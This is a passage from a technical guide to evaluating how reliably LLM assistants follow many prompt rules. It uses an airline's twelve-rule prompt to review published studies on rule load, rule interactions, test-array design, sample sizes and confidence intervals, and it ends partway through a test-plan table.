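He ran 2,958 of these tasks on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and used the 642,430 required replacements to separate the effects of several factors on accuracy. With the other factors held constant, each doubling of the number of rules multiplied the odds of a correct replacement by about 0.65. At that rate, odds of 99 to 1 (99% accuracy) with one rule would fall to about 5 to 1 (83%) with 128 rules, after seven doublings. This is evidence that adding rules lowers accuracy even when the rules are independent.

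The density of replacements mattered more. With eight rules, the model got about half of the replacements right when the text had only eight different words, so that every word needed replacing, and nearly all of them right when the text had 64 different words. A rule count can be a poor measure of load if some rules apply once in a reply and others apply to every sentence. For the airline, C1 is probably harder to follow in a reply that lists ten prices than in a reply that states one.

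Kutomanov defines *instruction capacity* as the number of rules a model can handle while getting a given share of replacements right. At 95% accuracy, GPT-4o mini's capacity was 37 or 38 rules, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. If each rule applied once and failures were independent, a model with 95% accuracy would follow 37 rules without error only 15% of the time.

The model also lost its place in the text in about a third of the tasks, for example by skipping lines or stopping early. The length of the text and the density of replacements affected how often this happened, but the number of rules did not. Someone who looked only at the total score might have attributed these failures to the number of rules.

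### Position and format

A rule's position in the prompt can affect whether a model follows it, mainly in long lists. In IFScale, error rates for the first and last thirds of the keywords were about equal in short lists. Models favored early keywords most strongly at 150 to 200 keywords, and the difference mostly shrank beyond 300. In Kutomanov's test, GPT-4o mini followed the first eight rules about equally well but was clearly worse at rules 65 to 128. Vasileva tested at most twelve rules and found almost no relationship between position and success.

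Purpura and colleagues report that Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models favored early rules, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models favored late ones. But their method mixes position with rule count, because every prompt has a first rule and only 20-rule prompts have a twentieth. If a model does worse on long lists, it will score lower on late positions even if position itself has no effect. Comparing positions within lists of the same length avoids this problem.

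Eliav tested whether the format of the rules matters by writing the same rules as markdown (text with simple marks for headings and lists), plain text, ordinary paragraphs or a table. No format was consistently best. Qwen 35B did slightly better with plain text, by 4.8 percentage points at 160 rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash did 18.1 points worse with paragraphs than with plain text at 40 rules, partly because some of its replies contained leaked reasoning instead of an essay.

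Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message had effects of similar size. At 160 rules, the move raised the per-rule rate by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 for Qwen 35B, lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. A tester who varies the number of rules should therefore use the format and placement that the operator will deploy. Shuffling the rules makes sense when measuring the decline, but a test of the finished prompt should use its actual order.

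### Why the limits range from a handful to thousands

The studies seem to disagree about how many rules a model can follow.

| Rules | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Varied writing rules | GPT-5.5 | All-rules rate below 50% at 7 rules |
| Five fixed rules plus word rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | All-rules rate of 75% at 20 rules and 24% at 40 |
| Word replacements | GPT-4o mini | 95% of replacements correct at 37–38 rules |
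| Keywords, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 | Nearly perfect per-rule rate at 150 rules |
| Keywords, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Per-rule rate of 99% at 5,000 rules |

The kind of rule makes the largest difference, since GPT-5.5 appears in both the first and last rows. Even without a load effect, a small change in reliability changes the half-success point a lot.

| Per-rule pass rate | Half-success point |
|---|---|
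| 90% | 7 rules |
| 95% | 14 rules |
| 99% | 69 rules |
| 99.9% | 693 rules |

If a model's failure rate per rule falls to a tenth, it can follow a list about ten times as long. A model that almost never omits a required keyword can therefore follow hundreds of keyword rules, but it may manage only a few rules that require counting.

Many of an operator's rules may be easier to follow than the ones in these tests. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with several turns, compares format rules that a program can check with requirements that users routinely state, such as keeping a persona or staying within a subject. Models satisfied 37.5% of the format rules on average and 90.6% of the routine requirements. The second figure may be less reliable because programs can't easily check those requirements. Still, the difference suggests that the airline's word limit is more likely to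 cause trouble than its ban on discussing other airlines.

Even within one experiment, the number of rules a model appears to handle can depend on the score used. Eliav fitted a curve to the rate at which Claude Haiku 4.5 followed individual rules and put its turning point at about 98 rules. But at 40 rules, only 12% of Haiku's replies followed every rule. Eliav suggests redesigning a prompt at about 40 rules, for example by splitting the rules across several steps, but has not tested whether this helps.

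Newer and larger models generally do better, but how much better depends on how the rules are arranged. Goldstein and colleagues compared models on documents in which each rule applies to one section. When the number of rules per section was fixed, adding rules elsewhere in the document had only a mild effect on the strongest models, while smaller models continued to get worse. The strongest models didn't keep this advantage on tasks in which all the rules apply to the same text. For the airline, these results suggest that conditional rules may have little effect on a strong model's performance when they aren't triggered, but that replies that trigger several rules at once need separate testing.

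The effect of adding rules also depends on the task. The earlier version of Vasileva's study also asked ten models to choose objects in images according to up to eight rules. Four got worse by about as much as the text models did, but the other six leveled off or improved. Kutomanov describes experiments by Mittal in which models had to follow format rules while doing increasingly hard tasks, such as solving a chain of arithmetic problems. Compliance fell by 2% to 21% overall, and by up to 50% for rules about the end of the reply. Compliance with bans hardly changed. The airline's F3 requires the case number at the end of the reply, so the airline should test it on complicated refund requests as well as simple questions.

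## Finding out whether particular rule combinations cause failures

In conventional software, one or two conditions are usually enough to trigger a failure. If language models behaved the same way, the airline could fix many failures by finding and rewriting a few pairs of rules.

### Separating pair effects from difficulty and load

To separate interactions from the difficulty of each rule and the effect of the rule count, a tester can use a logistic model that gives each of them its own term:

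ln(Pᵢ ÷ (1 − Pᵢ)) = aᵢ + b × (n − 1) + sum of dᵢⱼ for every other rule j in the prompt

Here Pᵢ is the chance that a reply follows rule i, aᵢ reflects how easy that rule is to follow on its own, and b is the effect of adding a typical rule. The pair term dᵢⱼ is the difference between rule j's effect on rule i and that typical effect. Suppose aᵢ is 3, b is −0.1 and all the pair terms are zero. The model follows rule i in 95% of replies when it is the only rule and in 87% when it is one of twelve. If one of the other eleven rules has a pair term of −1.5, the rate falls from 87% to 60%.

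Twelve rules have 132 pair terms, two for each pair, because rule C3 might affect rule F1 more than F1 affects C3. A few dozen prompts are too few to measure them all.

Adding too many pair terms to a regression can make its predictions worse. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of an AI agent, such as planning, memory and tool use. A regression with one term per component explained 91.6% of the variation in scores, and adding ten pair terms raised this to 93.7%. But when Liu predicted each combination's score from the other 31, the simpler regression explained 87% of the variation and the one with pair terms only 75%, because the pair terms had mostly fitted noise.

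This doesn't prove that the components had no effect on each other, because Liu had only 32 results for 16 parameters and tool use dominated the scores. In one set of runs, adding self-reflection to tool use lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter model but raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter one. The airline should therefore start without pair terms, add only the pairs it has a reason to suspect, and keep them only if they improve predictions for prompts it held back. It should also repeat the analysis when it changes models.

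### Rules that fail in the same replies

Most of the published evidence concerns a different question: whether two rules tend to fail in the same replies. The usual measure is the correlation φ (phi):

φ = (B − fᵢ × fⱼ) ÷ √(fᵢ(1 − fᵢ) × fⱼ(1 − fⱼ))

where fᵢ and fⱼ are the shares of replies that break each rule and B is the share that break both. Suppose an assistant breaks each of two rules in 20 of 100 replies. If the failures are unrelated, about four replies break both rules and φ is zero. If φ is 0.5, twelve replies break both.

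Vasileva calculated φ separately for each model, comparing only prompts with the same number of rules, and took the median across models. The average over 601 pairs was 0.067, which in the example would mean that five replies break both rules instead of four. φ was within 0.05 of zero for 54% of pairs.

The highest φ values are for pairs of rules that depend on the same feature of the reply. One pair, with a φ of 0.501, requires an exact number of sentences and an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word. A reply with the wrong number of sentences breaks both rules. Two rules about the numbers in a reply had a φ of 0.490. When Vasileva grouped the rules by the feature they depend on, absolute correlations averaged 0.113 within groups and 0.058 between them. Grouping the rules by type, such as lexical or structural, made no significant difference.

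This is good evidence that failures seldom occur together. But φ can't show whether one rule makes another harder to keep, because Vasileva could calculate it only from prompts that contained both rules. Suppose that adding C3 raises the share of replies that break F1 from 8% to 30%, and that replies break F1 equally often whether or not they keep C3. Then φ would be zero even though the interaction is large.

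Negative values are more informative because they suggest a trade-off, in which replies that keep one rule tend to break the other. A negative φ means that fewer replies keep both rules than independence would predict, so Vasileva is wrong to describe it as a sign that two rules are easier to follow together. Only one pair fell below −0.05, at −0.055. This is evidence against strong trade-offs among her rules, but she had already screened out rules that clash outright, and a median across models can hide a trade-off that affects only a few of them.

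### Why more replies passed than independence predicts

As the previous section showed, 5.7% of replies in Vasileva's study kept all eight of their rules. That is far more than we would expect from the average per-rule rate if each rule were kept or broken independently. Averaging strong and weak models could explain part of this gap, and we can estimate how much from Vasileva's results for each model.

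| Assumption | Predicted all-rules rate at eight rules |
|---|---|
| Every model keeps 40.7% of rules, and failures are independent | 0.08% |
| Each model keeps its own share of rules, and failures are independent | 1.5% |
| The same, but with a φ of 0.067 for every pair | 2.7% |
| Measured | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 followed 80.2% of rules and accounts for about three quarters of the 1.5%. The third row, which uses a beta-binomial model, shows that even a weak correlation matters when it affects all 28 pairs of rules in a prompt.

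Differences in difficulty between rules raise the all-rules rate only if easy rules tend to appear together. If models kept half of the rule types 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, random pairs of rules would pass 25% of the time. The rate would be the same if models kept every rule 50% of the time, because the easy pairs and the hard pairs balance out. Screening may group easy rules together to some extent, since it rejects 82% of eight-rule sets.

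Failures that affect a whole reply, such as refusals and missing answer tags, probably explain most of the rest. Missing tags were common for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which kept 30.2% and 12.1% of the rules when given eight. If every reply from these two models had kept either all the rules or none, they would have contributed 2.8 percentage points to the average across 15 models. The median φ mostly doesn't reflect such failures because most models rarely had them.

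None of this shows that one rule made the model less likely to follow another. When rules fail together, the same number of breaches is concentrated in fewer replies, whereas a harmful interaction reduces how often the model follows an individual rule.

Vasileva also reports a "synergy", meaning that replies passed more often than the pass rates of their rules would predict, but she calls it a base-rate artifact. It is largest, at 26 points, for prompts with only one rule, where there is nothing to combine. The predictions evidently used each rule's average pass rate over all rule counts, which is too low for prompts with few rules.

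### IBM's conflict scores

Elder and colleagues, who work at IBM, base their view that conflict between rules lowers compliance on a conflict score, which works as follows:

1. For a prompt with n rules, make a new prompt for every pair of rules, with the same user query.
2. Generate several replies to each new prompt.
3. For each pair, find how often a reply breaks at least one of the two rules.
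4. Add up the results for all pairs, counting each pair in both orders, and divide by n.

The table gives Llama-3.3-70B's average scores and their correlation with the share of rules followed, which Elder and colleagues measured after having the model rewrite its replies. The third column, which is not in the paper, is the score divided by n − 1, or the average failure rate per pair.

| Rules | Average conflict score | Score ÷ (n − 1) | Correlation with compliance |
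|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.79 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.22 | −0.63 |
| 6 | 1.17 | 0.23 | −0.46 |
| 8 | 1.59 | 0.23 | −0.42 |
| 10 | 2.03 | 0.23 | −0.37 |

The score rises because larger prompts contain more pairs of rules. The average pair is no harder in a prompt with ten rules than in one with two.

The score also counts any failure as a conflict. With two rules in the prompt, the model followed 88% of them. If the failures were independent, 1 − 0.88², or 23%, of replies would break at least one rule, which is almost exactly the failure rate per pair in the table. Two rules that are each hard to follow can therefore have a high conflict score without affecting each other. To measure conflict alone, the tester would have to subtract the failures expected from each rule when paired with an unrelated one.

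The correlation of −0.79 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a prompt with two rules contains only one pair, so its conflict score is the failure rate of the same prompt on other runs. The correlation mainly shows that prompts that fail often on some runs also fail often on others. With ten rules, the pairs differ from the full prompt, and the correlation is −0.37. The score then accounts for about 14% of the variation in compliance, and the difficulty of individual rules could explain much of that.

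The score rises when rules actually contradict each other. When Elder and colleagues stopped screening out incompatible rules, the average score with ten rules rose by 18%. An operator could use the score to find pairs of rules worth examining, but would then need to check whether each rule also fails without the other.

### Correlated rules in MOSAIC

Purpura and colleagues looked for interactions between rules in their benchmark, MOSAIC. For each model, they listed the pairs of rules whose compliance correlated above 0.2 or below −0.2. The rules in each pair appear together in well over 1,000 of the 4,000 prompts, so the correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, though other explanations are harder to dismiss.

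| Pair of rules | Model | Correlation | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use positive language; avoid contradictions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.92 | The same judge model scored both |
| Put the text in dashed lists; write 2–3 paragraphs | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | Both checkers depend on line breaks |
| Begin with a set marker; reply in JSON, a data format | Qwen3 8B | −0.53 | Almost no reply broke either rule |
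| Use certain keywords; avoid certain keywords | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.44 | Both lists come from the same five keywords per product and may overlap |
| Use certain keywords; reach a set level of reading ease | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.34 | The keywords may be long words |

The Qwen3 result shows how misleading these correlations can be. Purpura and colleagues describe it as a structural conflict, but the model began with the marker in 100% of replies and used JSON in 99.6%. Pass/fail verdicts with so few failures can't produce a correlation of −0.53, so the calculation probably used the graded scores behind them. An operator who tried to fix this conflict would have almost no failures to fix.

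Many of the positive correlations are between qualities such as tone, clarity and consistency, all scored by GPT-4o-mini. The judge may give high marks on every quality to a reply that it rates highly overall, and a few garbled replies would fail on all of them. The correlations also combine prompts of every length. If models break more rules of all kinds in long prompts, the load effect alone can make two unrelated rules appear linked.

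Load can't explain the negative correlations, and the one between keywords and reading ease is the most convincing. It ranges from −0.28 to −0.34 in both Llama models, Qwen3 and Mixtral. The mechanism is plausible, because standard reading-ease formulas give lower scores to text with long, many-syllable words, and the required keywords include "flexibility" and "motivation". But the correlation isn't among the pairs listed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Differences between products could also contribute, because a savings account may be harder to describe simply than a pair of earbuds. Comparing replies about the same product, with and without the keyword rule, would show how much of the effect comes from the rule.

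### Directed influences

A correlation is the same in both directions, but one rule could affect another without being affected in return. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, try to measure this. They generate 11 replies to a prompt, score how well each reply follows each rule, and calculate:

influence of i on j = (average score of j in all replies − average score of j in replies that keep i) ÷ average score of j in all replies

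If the result is above 0.3, they say rule i interferes with rule j. They report that conflicting constraints account for 27.3% of their three benchmarks.

For rules that a reply either keeps or breaks, the measure has no direction. The formula simplifies to

1 − (share of replies that keep both) ÷ (share that keep i × share that keep j)

which doesn't change when i and j trade places. Only graded scores can give different values in the two directions. Even then, both rules are in the prompt every time, so the measure can't show what would happen if one were removed.

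Eleven replies is also a very small sample. If a model keeps each of two unrelated rules in six of the 11 replies, there is an 18% probability that it will keep both in two or fewer replies by chance alone, and a count that low is enough to label the rules as interfering.

Zhao and colleagues use the measure to decide where to add "bridge constraints", extra instructions that help a model reconcile two rules. This method raised the share of rules that GPT-4o followed on IFEval from 78.9% to 88.7%. When they treated all pairs alike instead of using the measured influences, the share still rose to 83.6%. On ComplexBench, about half of the improvement also remained. The measure therefore seems to contain some useful information about pairs, but much of the benefit comes from other parts of the method.

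### How far the software finding carries over

Some language model failures need only one condition, as when a model breaks a rule even though it was given no others. The load effect needs many rules, and it hardly matters which ones. Failures that depend on a particular pair seem uncommon among the writing rules in benchmarks. Harada and colleagues accurately forecast results on ManyIFEval without using any information about pairs, which supports this.

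This evidence is weaker for an operator's rules, which nobody has screened for conflicts and which may be conditional. Strong links between rules mostly involve a shared feature of the reply, as contradictions often do, so the airline should test these pairs first:

- F1 and C3, or F1 and P2: length
- F3 and P1: the end of the reply, where the assistant might naturally ask for the booking reference
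- L1 and L2: the language of a banned word
- C2 and C3: the names of other airlines

### Removing rules one at a time

If the full prompt fails too often, the airline can look for the cause by changing one rule at a time:

1. Choose one rule that the assistant often breaks and one kind of conversation in which this happens. Run that conversation several times to confirm the failure rate.
2. Replace each of the other eleven rules in turn with a neutral one, such as a ban on the word "zebra". The prompt then still has twelve rules.
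3. Look for a replacement that reduces the failures much more than the others do.
4. Replace the failing rule instead, and see whether the assistant now follows the suspected rule more often.
5. Test the two rules with ten neutral ones. If the failures disappear, at least one more rule is involved.

Deleting rules would also reduce the load. Replacing them with neutral rules limits this problem, but a ban on the word "zebra" is probably less demanding than the rule it replaces, so the airline should compare all eleven replacements. If each one reduces failures slightly, load is the likely cause.

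This method can miss a rule that causes a failure if another rule would cause the same failure on its own. Suppose an injured customer asks for a refund, and C3 and P2 each add enough text to exceed the word limit. Replacing either rule still leaves the reply too long, so neither appears to matter. The airline can find such rules by starting with F1 and eleven neutral rules, then putting the real rules back one at a time.

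The tester should also read some of the failing replies, because a faulty checker can make rules appear to interact when they don't. Vasileva's audit of an earlier version of her benchmark found 126 cases involving a rule that required a numbered list and another that banned digits. Models had satisfied both by writing "one. Mouse, two. Rabbit", but the list checker recognized only digits. The airline could have a similar problem if its program for checking C1 mistook the case number required by F3 for a price without a currency code.

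### Locating and detecting arrays

Removing rules one at a time works best when the airline already knows which rule is failing. To search for any faulty pair of rules, it can choose a set of prompts in advance so that the pattern of failures identifies the cause.

A covering array doesn't guarantee that you can tell which combination caused a failure. If only the full prompt in the airline's seven-prompt array fails, any of the 30 pairs that appear in no other prompt could be responsible.

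A *locating array* is a covering array in which every combination appears in a different set of tests. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Dougherty, Green and Kim, 2023) gives an example with seven tests for four on/off factors, where just covering every pair needs five. If exactly one pair of settings causes failures, the set of failing tests identifies it.

A *detecting array* meets the stricter condition that every harmless combination appears in at least one test that contains no faulty ones. The tester can then rule out every combination that appears in a passing test, and only the faulty ones remain. Both kinds of array work only if there are no more faulty combinations than the tester planned for. Planning for more takes a lot of computation. With 20 factors of three settings each, checking whether an array can locate two faulty pairs takes more than a trillion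 comparisons.

The airline may not need a special array, because its twelve six-rule prompts, made from two different groupings of the rules, can already distinguish most pairs. Of the 66 pairs, 54 each appear in a set of prompts that no other pair shares. The other twelve fall into six sets of two, and the two pairs in each set appear in exactly the same prompts. For example, the pair F1 and L2 appears in the same prompts as the pair F2 and L1.

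For example, F1 and C3 appear together in only two of the twelve prompts:

- F1, F2, F3, C1, C2, C3
- F1, L1, L3, C1, C3, P3

Suppose the airline runs a refund request with all twelve prompts, and the assistant often exceeds the word limit in these two but rarely in the other four that contain F1. Apart from F1, the two prompts share only C1 and C3. C1 also appears in two of the other four, so C3 is the likely cause.

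Because replies vary from run to run, the airline has to compare failure rates instead of single results. To allow for unpredictable systems, Dougherty and colleagues require the sets of tests for any two combinations to differ by a minimum number of tests, which makes one misleading result less likely to point to the wrong pair. They also note that choosing each test after seeing the last result, as in the removal procedure, may not suit such systems. The airline can still use that procedure if it repeats each step often enough.

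### A worked case: the word limit and the fare rule

Suppose that with the full prompt, 30% of refund refusals break the limit in F1 by running to 120 words or more, compared with only 4% of other replies. The airline suspects that C3, which makes the assistant cite the fare rule, is making the refusals too long. But refusing a refund may take more words than answering other questions, even without a citation. The airline therefore replaces one rule at a time with a neutral one and collects 200 replies from each prompt, using the same refund requests every time.

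| Rules in the prompt | Replies that break F1 | Replies that break C3 |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 30% | 10% |
| C3 replaced | 8% | – |
| F1 replaced | – | 4% |
| One of the other ten replaced | 27–32% | 8–11% |

Even without C3, 8% of refund refusals exceed the length limit, compared with 4% of other replies. But C3 accounts for most of the problem. It multiplies the odds of breaking F1 by about five, while no other rule makes much difference. F1 also makes the assistant more likely to omit the citation C3 requires.

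The airline can also check whether the assistant keeps both rules as often as the success rates for each rule predict. *TestifAI* describes a similar test for image and text classifiers. The test multiplies the success rates measured under single changes, such as blur or brightness, then uses a chi-squared test to compare the products with the rates measured under pairs of changes. For the airline, the rates with a neutral partner predict that the assistant will keep both rules in 0.92 × 0.96, or 88%, of replies. If no reply breaks both, the measured share is 60%. With 200 replies, that 28-point gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

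The other measures would have made this interaction hard to see. When φ is calculated from only the replies to the full prompt, it is −0.22, which suggests only a modest trade-off. Zhao and colleagues' influence score is 0.05, far below their threshold of 0.3. If the two rules failed this often when tested as a pair, 40% of replies would count toward the IBM conflict score, but the same percentage would count for two unrelated rules that each failed 22.5% of the time.

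The airline still has to find out why the rules interfere. It writes a 70-word refusal that cites "fare rule 6.2", which proves a reply can follow both rules. It then reads the replies that were too long and finds that the assistant usually quoted the whole fare rule. The word counter was right, and the problem is the wording of C3, which doesn't say how to cite the fare rule.

Adding "by number, without quoting it" to C3 should solve the problem. If the rate of overlong refusals falls from 30% to around 8%, the explanation was probably correct. The airline should then rerun its other tests, because new wording can cause new conflicts. For example, one bridge constraint that Zhao and colleagues suggest for fitting a comprehensive answer into 200 words is to use bullet points, which F2 forbids.

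## Deciding how many runs to make and what to report

A model's replies vary from run to run, so the airline has to run its tests many times. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares such tests to flaky tests in ordinary software, which can pass on one run and fail on the next without any change to the program. The airline needs a few dozen replies to see a common failure, but hundreds to show that a serious failure is rare or that one prompt is better than another.

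### Covering each combination more than once

If a pair of rules causes a breach in 10% of replies, the chance of seeing no breach in N replies is 0.9ᴺ, which first falls below 5% at N = 29. In the covering design of six prompts described earlier, most pairs appear together in only one prompt. The airline would therefore have to run each prompt 29 times, or 174 runs in total, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach from such a pair.

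| How often the pair fails | Replies needed | Total for six prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 174 |
| 5% | 59 | 354 |
| 2% | 149 | 894 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,794 |

These runs should use different customer messages. If the 10% failure rate comes from one message in ten that always fails, sending the same message 29 times will probably miss the failure.

The airline can also vary the prompts. In *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index*, Calbert and Dougherty (2022) study arrays in which every combination appears in at least λ (lambda) tests, where λ is the array's index. They recommend these arrays for systems whose behavior varies from run to run. A pair of on/off rules has four settings, so such an array needs at least 4λ tests, and repeating an ordinary array λ times is always enough. For the airline's twelve rules and λ = 29, the smallest array has between 116 and 203 tests.

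The twelve six-rule prompts built earlier from two groupings have an index of 2, since every setting of every pair occurs in at least two of them. Running each prompt on 15 messages takes 180 runs and gives at least 30 replies for each setting of every pair. This is only six more runs than the six-prompt design needs, and it also shows how often each rule in a pair fails without the other. The messages must again trigger the conditional rules.

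### How precise a pass rate is

Suppose the airline sends 300 different messages and 276 of the replies (92%) keep every applicable rule. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every score. For pass/fail results, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ N)

where p is the pass rate. Here it is 1.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 88.9% to 95.1%.

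This formula fails for small samples and for rates near 100%. If 20 replies out of 20 pass, the standard error is zero, which would mean that the airline knows the rate exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known pass rates. With 100 results each, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

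(p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) ÷ (1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96

For 20 passes out of 20, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. For 276 out of 300, it is 88.4% to 94.6%, close to what the simpler formula gives. Miller considers the simpler formula adequate when there are many questions. Bowyer and colleagues reply that nobody can say in advance how many is enough. Using the Wilson interval every time has no downside for the airline.

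A tester who sees no failures in N replies can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. If the true rate were 3/N, N replies would contain no failures only about 5% of the time. After 300 replies without a failure, the airline can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

The 1% bound holds only if the rule applies to all 300 replies. If one customer in 200 has an injury, 300 random conversations will include about 1.5 injuries on average, so finding no breaches is almost no evidence that the model obeys P2. The bound is also higher if the judge misses breaches. The judge in the earlier validation example missed 42% of breaches of P3, so if it reports none in 300 replies, the bound is 1% ÷ 0.58, or 1.7%.

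### Replies that are not independent

These formulas assume that results are independent, but replies to the same message are not independent because some messages are harder than others. Miller recalculated the standard error for DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, and found that it was three times as large once he allowed for the shared passages.

Repeating the same message also adds less information than sending a new one. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports results for 16 models that attempted each programming problem five times. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only about 14% compared with a single attempt.

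A standard formula converts repeated replies into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of replies to each message and r is the correlation between them. The 14% figure implies that r is about 0.75. If the airline's messages behaved the same way, five replies to each of 60 messages would be worth about 75 independent replies, not 300. The interval around 92% would widen from about ±3 points to ±6. Customer messages may differ from programming problems, so the airline should estimate r from its own results.

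Calculating a pass rate for each message and treating the 60 rates as the data avoids the need for the formula. The standard error is then their standard deviation divided by √60. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals of this kind are still too narrow when there are only a few messages, and they provide code for a Bayesian alternative.

Checks within one reply are also related. The two assistants compared earlier each passed 950 of 1,000 checks, spread over 100 replies. Treating the checks as independent gives an interval of ±1.4 points for both, which is too wide for assistant A and too narrow for assistant B. Calculating from each reply's score gives ±1.0 for A, which never broke more than one rule in a reply, and ±3.0 for B, which broke five rules in every reply where it broke any. Kutomanov, whose requests averaged more than 200 checks each, likewise accounts for differences in difficulty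 between requests.

Sending more messages won't reduce some of the airline's uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes part of the error in a score to the choice of prompt wording, judge and temperature (the setting that controls how random the replies are). If a different judge would have given 88%, a narrow interval around 92% is misleading.

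Lowering the temperature to get steadier results is a mistake unless the live assistant uses the lower setting. Miller shows that a lower temperature can change the average score and make scores differ more between messages. Some variation also remains, partly because providers process requests in batches.

### Telling two prompts apart

Suppose the airline has rewritten a rule and wants to know whether the all-rules rate has improved. If it tests each version on separate messages, Miller's formula for the number of messages per version simplifies to

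n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none.

| Old rate | New rate | Replies needed for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 197 |
| 90% | 95% | 432 |
| 90% | 92% | 3,211 |
| 98% | 99% | 2,316 |

Sending the same messages to both versions reduces the number of messages needed, because a hard message then affects both. If 6% of messages pass only with the new prompt and 1% pass only with the old one, the airline can detect the improvement from 90% to 95% with 212 messages instead of 432.

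A comparison based on a handful of replies can easily mislead. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) analyzed 12,000 answers to a request for new uses for plastic bottles. Between 11% and 34% of the variation came from differences between answers by the same model to the same prompt. Rule-following may vary less than creativity, but an airline that tries each prompt only once could still choose the worse prompt.

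### False alarms among 66 pairs

If the airline tests all 66 pairs of rules for an interaction and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each test, it should expect about three false alarms even if no pair interacts. If it tests each pair in both directions (for example, whether C3 harms F1 and whether F1 harms C3), it should expect six or seven.

The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk of a false positive by the number of tests. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) applies it to ten comparisons of programming agents, and all ten differences remained significant. With 66 pairs, the threshold for each pair would fall from 5% to 0.076%, and the airline would need more than twice as many replies to detect the same effect.

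Retesting only the flagged pairs, with new messages, takes fewer runs. The airline shouldn't add the old results to the new ones, because it may have flagged a pair by chance. With five flagged pairs, it can use a significance threshold of 1% for each. To confirm that a second rule raises the first rule's failure rate from 4% to 14%, it then needs about 186 replies with the second rule and 186 with a neutral replacement.

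The first screen can also miss real interactions. With 15 messages for each of the twelve six-rule prompts, it would flag an increase from 4% to 14% only three or four times in ten. It would flag an increase from 8% to 30%, as large as the effect of C3 on F1 in the worked case, about two times in three. The airline should also retest any pair it had reason to suspect beforehand, even if the screen did not flag it.

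### Passing once, on average or every time

Two assistants that each answer ten messages ten times can both give 90 passing replies out of 100, even if one fails the same message every time and the other fails each message once.

| Assistant | Messages passed at least once | Average pass rate | Messages passed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails one message | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fails each message once | 100% | 90% | 0% |

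Papers usually write "pass@k" for the share of tasks that a model completes at least once in k tries, and "pass^k" for the share it completes in all k. When k is 1, both equal the average success rate. *τ-bench* introduced pass^k for customer-service agents. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in one try but only 25% in all eight tries.

Current models still show this gap. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 tasks in areas such as retail, hotel bookings and insurance, each with a written policy, and ran every task 20 times. The last column of the table is the every-time rate divided by the average, a consistency measure from *SEATauBench* (2026).

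| Model | Average | All 20 tries | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.21 |

Opus 5 completed nearly half of the tasks 20 times in a row. That would almost never happen if it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, so its failures must be concentrated in the other tasks. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once, so reporting only its best try would make it look excellent. About 80% of the failures came from agents that didn't recover from problems with their software tools, so these figures aren't rates of rule-breaking.

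Each airline customer sees only one reply, so the average is the best guide to how many will receive a faulty one. The at-least-once rate is irrelevant unless the airline's software generates several replies and picks one. The every-time rate is useful for questions that thousands of customers ask, and for repairs. A message that always fails suggests a badly worded rule or a conflict, and the airline can reproduce the problem at will. Consistent replies needn't be identical. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, considers varied wording harmless as long as the answers don't switch between acceptable and unacceptable.

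A tester should always report k, the number of runs, because the every-time rate can only fall as k rises. Even three runs can reveal a gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash got 54% of one group of 48 tasks right at least once in three attempts and 31% right every time.

### A complete test plan for the airline

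Before running any model, the airline defines what breaks each rule and writes a sample reply for each possible combination of triggers, to prove that the rules are compatible. It validates its checkers against human labels. Programs check F1 to F3 and L1 to L3, a judge model checks C3 and P1 to P3, and C1 and C2 need both. The airline then runs six stages.

| Stage | Prompts and messages | Scored replies | Main result |
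|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single rules | 12 one-rule prompts × 20 messages | 240 | Pass rate of each rule |
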